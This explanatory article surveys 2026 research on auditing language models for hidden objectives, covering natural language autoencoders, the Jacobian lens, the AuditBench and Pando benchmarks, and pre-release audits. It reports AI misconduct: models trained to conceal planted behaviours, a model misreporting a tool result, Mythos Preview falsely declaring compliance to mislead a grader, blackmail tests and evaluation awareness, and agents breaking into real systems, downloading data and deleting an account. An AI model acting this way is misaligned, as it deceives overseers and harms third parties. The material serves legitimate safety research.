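Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". In the original game, by contrast, every winning team had relied on finding the documents that described the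 errors.

NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that had only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. These agents did better than agents with all the data, which spent most of their time searching the post-training data because they expected to find the cause there. SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

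The NLA was trained only on generic text, but both of its halves began as copies of the audited model, so they started with what it had learned from the planted documents. An auditor of a real model could also make such copies. The choice of layer is a bigger problem, because an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which one to use. The researchers chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward model errors there. When they trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the output mentioned particular habits but not the reward models behind them.

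Even with that advantage, the agents failed more than 80% of the time when they had no training data. NLAs didn't help them find many more habits. They mainly helped the agents connect a habit with its cause. Anthropic has also used NLAs when auditing Claude models before release.

### Explanations that are partly invented

Explanations often contain false claims, which researchers call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the claims in explanations of such texts and check them, and they found some patterns:

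- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details.
- Claims that also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers looked for each claim at the last ten tokens of a text.
- Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true.

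They therefore read explanations for their themes and trust a detail more if it keeps coming up. This helps filter out one-off inventions, but a false idea could also recur.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each NLA, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in its explanations. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that someone's real name was coming up, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The 75% figure may be somewhat too high, because a correct claim about what the model plans to write next could also count as unsupported.

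The same explanations were so informative that another language model, given only an explanation, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that confabulation stayed about the same.

Training doesn't remove these errors, probably because they have little effect on the reconstruction score. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims in a released NLA's explanations one at a time and could detect an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed many real effects, but most details evidently matter little. Paraphrasing whole explanations did little harm, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstructor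 was relying on the gist of the explanation rather than on details such as names.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object more generally that a good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. A nickname can similarly identify a person without being accurate.

Lek and colleagues point to a further weakness in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Correctly describing it as horizontal rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, just as all four directions do. The reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve, so the verbalizer gets no reward for this information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the explanation can then help it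 choose between the remaining possibilities. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation.

Readers can easily catch false claims about the input by checking the text, but they can't check a claim that the model suspects a test or intends to mislead a grader this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. The warm start may encourage this, since its prompt asked Claude to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". Researchers can test such claims indirectly by steering the model, changing the prompt or searching the training data, but each test takes far more work than reading the explanation.

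### Private codes and training against a verbalizer

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could also develop a code, using words to mean something other than what a reader would understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes would probably destroy a code based on exact wording, but they lowered FVE only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. Summarising an explanation or removing its contradictions lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information. The researchers found little evidence of codes, but think enough training would probably produce them.

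Codes did appear in Dingeto's synthetic tests, where every text followed a template and the true content of each activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. Dingeto then scored the explanations with a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements kept their effect. An independent reconstructor is therefore a useful check, though results from small models and template sentences may not carry over to large NLAs.

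Using an NLA to train the model it reads would create a different danger. If, for example, developers penalised the model whenever an explanation mentioned deception, the model could become more honest, or it could learn to represent deceptive plans in a way the verbalizer doesn't put into words. The explanations would mention deception less in either case, so the NLA would no longer be an independent check.

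The nearest evidence is another of Dingeto's experiments, in which Dingeto trained a model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions. This removed information that probes had been able to read, and new probes couldn't recover it, yet the model predicted text as well as before. The experiment shows that training a model to suit the system that reads its activations can make them less informative without any visible loss of ability. It doesn't show that a model would learn to hide bad intentions, because Dingeto wasn't penalising them.

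### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a cheaper tool that produces single words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either straight away or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by measuring how the last layer's activation responds to a tiny change in an earlier one. If raising the earlier activation's second number by 0.01 raises the last one's fifth number by 0.02, that response is 2. A table of all such responses is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts:

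J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

Here ℓ is the earlier layer, t is the token where the change is made, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Averaging removes the effects that are specific to one prompt and keeps those that hold in general. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix that scores each token, and norm is the rescaling applied before it. If J_ℓ left the activation unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. The two tools agree closely in the last few layers, but the J-lens gives readable results earlier in the model.

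The method also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. J-space is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 directions, because about that many were meaningfully active at a time in the middle layers. The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variation.

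Changing that small part can change the model's answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and on 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

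To check whether J-space was special, the researchers found directions for these intermediate ideas without using the J-lens, then split each direction into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although that part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the idea from re-entering J-space in later layers.

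Other processing seems to bypass J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model handled a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-lens directions cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected simple tasks such as judging whether a text was positive.

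Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the global workspace of the human brain. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can use it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note several close similarities between J-space and this workspace. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. For auditing, it matters more whether a hidden aim would show up in J-space.

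In the model from the 2025 auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version without the planted objective, and the logit lens showed neither word. An auditor would still have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer innocent requests for code, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens output. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating itself. The words may therefore have reflected the subject of those documents as well as an intention to deceive.

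### What critics dispute about the J-lens

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, accepts the central finding that models store intermediate results in a form that other parts of the network can use. The reviewer's team reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model.

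The reviewer sees J-space as a rough approximation to this working memory. The lens will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, because a concept may have no single-token name and averaging over ordinary text introduces noise. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the single-token problem and add that the words come without structure, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. This seriously limits the lens's use for finding goals, because a model that intends to deceive and one that is watching for deception could produce much the same list. A behaviour that has become automatic might not appear in J-space at all.

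Researchers also disagree about what the lens measures. Yan, Ding and colleagues' *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyzes it mathematically as a linear approximation with some bias that mainly captures a few concepts the model may express soon. That would make it less suited to detecting an aim that matters only much later.

The reviewer was most doubtful about experiments that removed words and then let the model write freely. In one, the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "test" while Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail someone. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test had helped restrain the model. The reviewer thinks this is probably part of the explanation, but notes that suppressing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, which could itself change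 its later reasoning.

The review recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses but expresses less confidence in using it to confirm them. In Anthropic's tests, an auditing agent with the lens did about as well as one with an NLA in some cases, using far fewer resources, but much worse in others, including a case of reward hacking. A reader of the review tested a released J-lens on a model that followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

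## Whether access to internals beats questioning the model

An auditor who finds a model's hidden objective by reading its activations might have found it with less effort by questioning the model. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one team found the planted objective with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), while another found it by writing the start of the model's answers and letting the model continue. Two 2026 benchmarks, AuditBench and Pando, compare these approaches on hundreds of models. On both, most white-box tools added little to what an auditor could learn by questioning the model.

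### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor wants to predict which loan applications a model will reject. An SAE shows an active feature for postcodes, so the auditor guesses that the model penalises certain areas, and the predictions turn out to be right. The auditor didn't need the SAE for this if the model would have given the postcode as its reason when asked.

A white-box tool may seem to work only because it supplies information that questioning the model would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. A fair test therefore compares an auditor who has the tool with one who asks the same questions and can also ask the model to explain itself.

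They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Suppose the auditor has to predict a model's yes-or-no decision Y on a new input X. The auditor has a record D of earlier questions and answers, the model's own explanation V and the tool's output W. Compare the best possible predictions with W and without it:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2), where I = I(Y; W | D, V, X)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which is how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides about 0.69 nats when both answers are equally likely. A tool that provides 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

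A simple case comes very close to this limit. Before using the tool, the auditor thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The tool raises the probability of "yes" to 55% half the time and lowers it to 45% the other half. The auditor's accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, and the tool has supplied 0.55 ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.5) ≈ 0.005 nats. If the auditor instead starts at 80% and the tool moves this to 85% or 75%, the tool supplies slightly more information, about 0.008 nats, but the auditor guesses "yes" either way, so accuracy stays at 80%. In general, the gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of the tool's shift in probability, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(I/2).

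The bound applies to ideal auditors, who use all the information they have. A real auditor may miss a pattern in the model's answers, and a tool that only draws attention to that pattern could help a lot without supplying new information. So if auditors measurably improve with a tool, that doesn't prove the tool found something questioning couldn't reveal.

### Fifty-six models trained to hide a behaviour

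*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a set of 56 models that have 14 hidden behaviours between them. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Most of the 14 are habits rather than objectives, though one is a secret goal of getting users attached to the model. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

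Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, the models trained on conversations confessed to their instilled behaviours on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, in two ways. The milder method was supervised fine-tuning on answers after another model had removed the confessions. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. After KTO, the confession rates were about 1% and 2%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two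 ways of instilling them and two ways of preventing confession gives 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool.

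| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side of a conversation, with another model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with another model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
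| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering with a vector for honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, so it may not act as the assistant that learned to keep a secret. The investigator made little use of this technique on its own, but did much better when a second model wrote up to 100 prompts at a time and returned all the results.

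White-box tools helped only with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for the best black-box tool. On models trained on conversations with the same milder training, white-box tools made almost no difference. On KTO models, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

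The documents probably explain much of this pattern. A model trained on 40,000 descriptions of its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it completes text, and its activations may represent the same subject matter. Anthropic's auditing game had the same weakness. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

The KTO result surprised at least one reader of the *AuditBench* announcement. The training against confession used only prompts and prefilled answers, so the reader expected white-box tools to hold up better than black-box ones. The white-box tools did not hold up better, even though nobody had trained the models to resist them.

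An interpretability tool can look indispensable if it is compared only with chat. Some models, for example, express scepticism whenever a conversation turns to specific laws on AI. With one such model, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 using SAE features about AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 attempts using prefilled answers and in 15 using text completion, with another model writing the prompts in both cases. It succeeded in 14 using activation oracles.

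### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator. They ran the tool on fixed prompts and asked one model to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour from the output alone. A second model, which knew the behaviour, judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't make the investigator more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

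Investigators often underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the investigator. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. The Petri transcripts caused a similar problem. In runs where the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

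Finally, evidence is easier to recognise when one already knows the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue in hindsight, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Investigators could misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries directly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, but the investigator took this for sycophancy.

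The design of the white-box tools may have widened the gap. The SAE tool only returned features from 50 fixed generic prompts, so the investigator couldn't apply it to its own conversations. In Anthropic's auditing game, SAEs were most useful when the auditor started from an example of the odd behaviour, but AuditBench didn't test that use. By contrast, the best-performing black-box tools let the investigator give the second model a hint about what to try.

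### Planted rules and false explanations

AuditBench shows which tools help an investigator, but it doesn't control how much the model's own explanations reveal. Pando, which appeared in April 2026, controls this directly. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on its year, price, interior and seven other facts. Each model learned a randomly generated rule that used only one to four of the facts, such as "yes if the year is 2010 or earlier".

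The models differed in how they explained themselves:

- Some learned to give their real reason after each decision.
- Some learned only to answer yes or no.
- Some learned to give a false reason, based on a rule that used entirely different facts.

The auditor, GPT-5.1, saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs, along with one tool's output for the same inputs, and wrote down the rule the model seemed to be following. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions on the new inputs that the rule predicted correctly.

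| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | **81.8** | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | **79.7** | **78.7** |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

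When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (which builds attribution graphs) gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

The gain is modest, and part of it may come from information already present in the ten decisions rather than from the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generated many possible rules, kept those consistent with the ten decisions, and took a majority vote. It had no access to the internals but scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. The best white-box method scored 2.6 and 0.2 points higher. The program had an unfair advantage because the form of the rules was built into it, but the ten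 decisions still contained information that GPT-5.1 had missed.

Relevance patching helped more with finding which facts a rule used than with predicting decisions. On a 100-point measure of how well the auditor identified those facts, it raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 for models without explanations. It gave the auditor little help in working out thresholds, such as how low a price had to be. It was more useful when data were scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, its advantage in accuracy was about 10 points.

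### What gradients measure

Gradient attribution estimates how strongly a decision depends on each part of the input. Let m be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The model begins by turning each token t into a list of numbers, eₜ, called its embedding. The score of fact j is:

sⱼ = Σ ‖∂m/∂eₜ‖, summed over the tokens t that state fact j

Each term measures how quickly m changes when the token's embedding changes slightly in the most influential direction. Suppose moving the embedding of "2008" by 0.01 changes m by at most 0.05, while moving the embedding of "red" by the same amount changes m by at most 0.002. The year scores 5 and the colour 0.2, so the model's decision probably depends on the year. Relevance patching (Jafari et al., 2025) is meant to give a less noisy estimate by replacing the gradients with rules for passing credit for the output back through the layers.

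Zhong and colleagues examined why these methods worked better than the others. For 80 car-buying models, they analyzed what explained the variation in the scores each method gave to five of the facts. With relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. This figure was 19% for ordinary gradients and about 2% for the logit lens. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored, with some facts scoring high whether or not the model used them.

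Their explanation is that most of the tools show how the model represents the task, while gradients show how it makes the decision. The prompt mentions all ten facts, so all ten may appear in the activations, and an auditor can't tell from a list of them which ones affect the decision.

An auditor looking for a hidden objective would find gradients harder to use. In Pando, the auditor already knows the ten possible causes and has a clear yes-or-no decision to explain, whereas a hidden objective may not correspond to any phrase in the prompt. Pando's auditors also couldn't choose their questions, so they couldn't change only the year and see whether the answer changed. Zhong and colleagues call letting auditors choose their questions a natural next step, and it would show whether gradients still have an advantage.

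An AI coding agent also spent about 25 hours trying to improve the method. It tested 78 variants, at a cost of about $600, and gained only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching. It tried SAE features, attention weights and other internal data, but found no new kind of useful signal.

### Whether the results apply to other models and tools

Defenders of white-box tools could object that the benchmarks are artificial. Pando's models are tiny by current standards, and their training damaged them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The original versions kept 86% of the base model's score on a test of chat quality, and the retrained ones did better. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so damage may have contributed to its poor result. In the same study, the auditor's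 accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% across five runs with the same model and tool, which shows how noisy these tests are.

Wang and colleagues then planted biases in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped the agent find a racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding an age bias. Black-box audits succeeded more often when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, as we would expect from the elicitation confounder. A tool's advantage over questioning can therefore depend on what the model says about the planted behaviour.

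Narrow fine-tuning is a more serious problem, but it probably makes white-box tools look better than they are. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. It used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools could detect the quirk still varied greatly with the training method. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, often made it harder to detect.

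Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models to imitate the original models' answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators. The best results usually came from comparing a model's activations before and after the quirk was added, but an auditor may not have the earlier version.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance and found that only 7 clearly showed their stated behaviour. These were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, not the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. Still, when a model rarely shows a behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it is weak evidence of a poor audit.

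AuditBench also gives the investigator ten guesses and includes no clean models, so it doesn't measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests false alarms could be common. An AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the answers came from direct questions, the auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that nothing had been planted. It usually reported a vague goal instead, such as maximising user engagement.

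Better tools have already changed some of the results. AuditBench derived its honesty vector from a single pair of answers and added it at every token. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) derived theirs from 50 situations in which a model had made a mistake and could either report it or hide it. They steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a threshold. This doubled the discovery rate for AuditBench's hidden behaviours. The original 22.3% therefore reflects one way of steering and doesn't show that honesty steering can't work.

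In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights that makes models describe what they have learned. This method scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested and 44% for the best white-box tool. Its lead over black-box methods is uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58.0% for their best black-box method. The method also doesn't fit neatly into either approach, because it requires access to the model's weights but the auditor still gets the answer by asking a question.

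Readers of the AuditBench announcement disagreed about how far its results apply to future tools. One considered the results meaningful evidence against using interpretability for audits, but still thought interpretability was fairly likely to help detect a model with coherent bad aims. Another replied that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible white-box methods, so the results were mainly evidence against current ones.

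The CHIVE experiments on unplanted behaviours suggest that a stronger investigator wouldn't make better use of the same tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs didn't help even an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code because of its parameter names, and renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

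The result was similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it didn't change when Claude Fable 5 optimised each tool's prompts and settings overnight. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. NLA output included such a statement for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with models that have planted quirks. Fine-tuning can make a model represent a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out. A hidden objective that arose in training might resemble either case.

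They also question the common defence that interpretability tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses, even if other methods have to confirm them. In each of the four published cases they examined, NLAs had helped explain a model's behaviour, but Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. This resembles the elicitation confounder, except that here the auditor could have got the idea by thinking about the behaviour, without questioning the model.

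Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark didn't allow tools that intervene on the model, such as steering, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. It also covered only behaviours whose causes researchers could confirm by editing the prompt. Auditors most need interpretability when no such check exists, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their benchmark is only a proxy for those cases, but regard failure on it as a bad sign.

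## Investigations of released models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text, to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Because these models had no planted answer to check against, each finding needed other evidence, and some findings had much more of it than others.

### Findings from two pre-release audits

The most convincing finding concerns a language error in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the NLA explanations well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each with a different language. In all of them, the language the model would later switch to appeared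 repeatedly in the explanations, and other foreign languages hardly ever did.

The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Finding them doesn't prove that they caused the switching, but such a specific guess was unlikely to be right by luck.

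In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence the output, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and when it wrote its answer, it attended more to its own result than to the tool's.

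The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The graph doesn't test this conclusion, which depends on where a word appears in explanations that are known to contain made-up details.

The Mythos Preview case came from a training transcript. The model had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway, and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True" at the top of its script. It gave no reason in its written output. The NLA explanations mentioned a grader that would check the work and described the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

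This is plausible, since a false declaration of compliance has little use except to convince whoever is checking. But for the same reason, an auditor might have guessed the motive without an NLA, as Claude Opus did from descriptions of the behaviour alone in the published cases that Karvonen and colleagues examined. Anthropic had already seen related behaviour in the model's outputs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

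### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Auditors have reason to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because it could undermine their other results. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it, and it did not mention a test in its reasoning. But the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

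Nobody can check this measure against the model's actual belief, because there is no independent record of that belief. The model's own statements can't provide one, since the aim is to find out what it leaves unsaid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether their measure changed as expected.

To measure suspicion in a transcript, they generated NLA explanations for 50 randomly chosen tokens of the model's responses. A second model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and a single positive was enough to flag the transcript. It agreed with the researchers' own judgements on 97% of 186 explanations. They then made three comparisons:

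1. They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rates for ordinary users' conversations were also low. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, the measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.
2. They steered the model with a vector built from two similar prompts, only one of which stated that the model was undergoing testing. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
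3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, these results are good evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but they don't show how suspicious the model is. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time, because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one explanation in a thousand, and its errors are independent. With 50 explanations per transcript, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. With 500, it would flag about 39%.

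The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant sentence. But even tokens right next to that sentence often had explanations that didn't mention a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't fully explain this.

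Recognising a test may not change what a model does. One explanation that counted as aware noted only that a coding problem matched the format of a well-known benchmark. A model could recognise that format and still write the same code.

An auditor could instead ask the model whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question might lead the model to put together clues it hadn't considered earlier, and that a deceptive model might lie. Uncertainty about how often models suspect a test also affects decisions about release. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

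### The cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September.

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

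| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Practice targets in a replica of the internet |
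| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried repeatedly to quit, then broke into an outside system | Part of the exercise |

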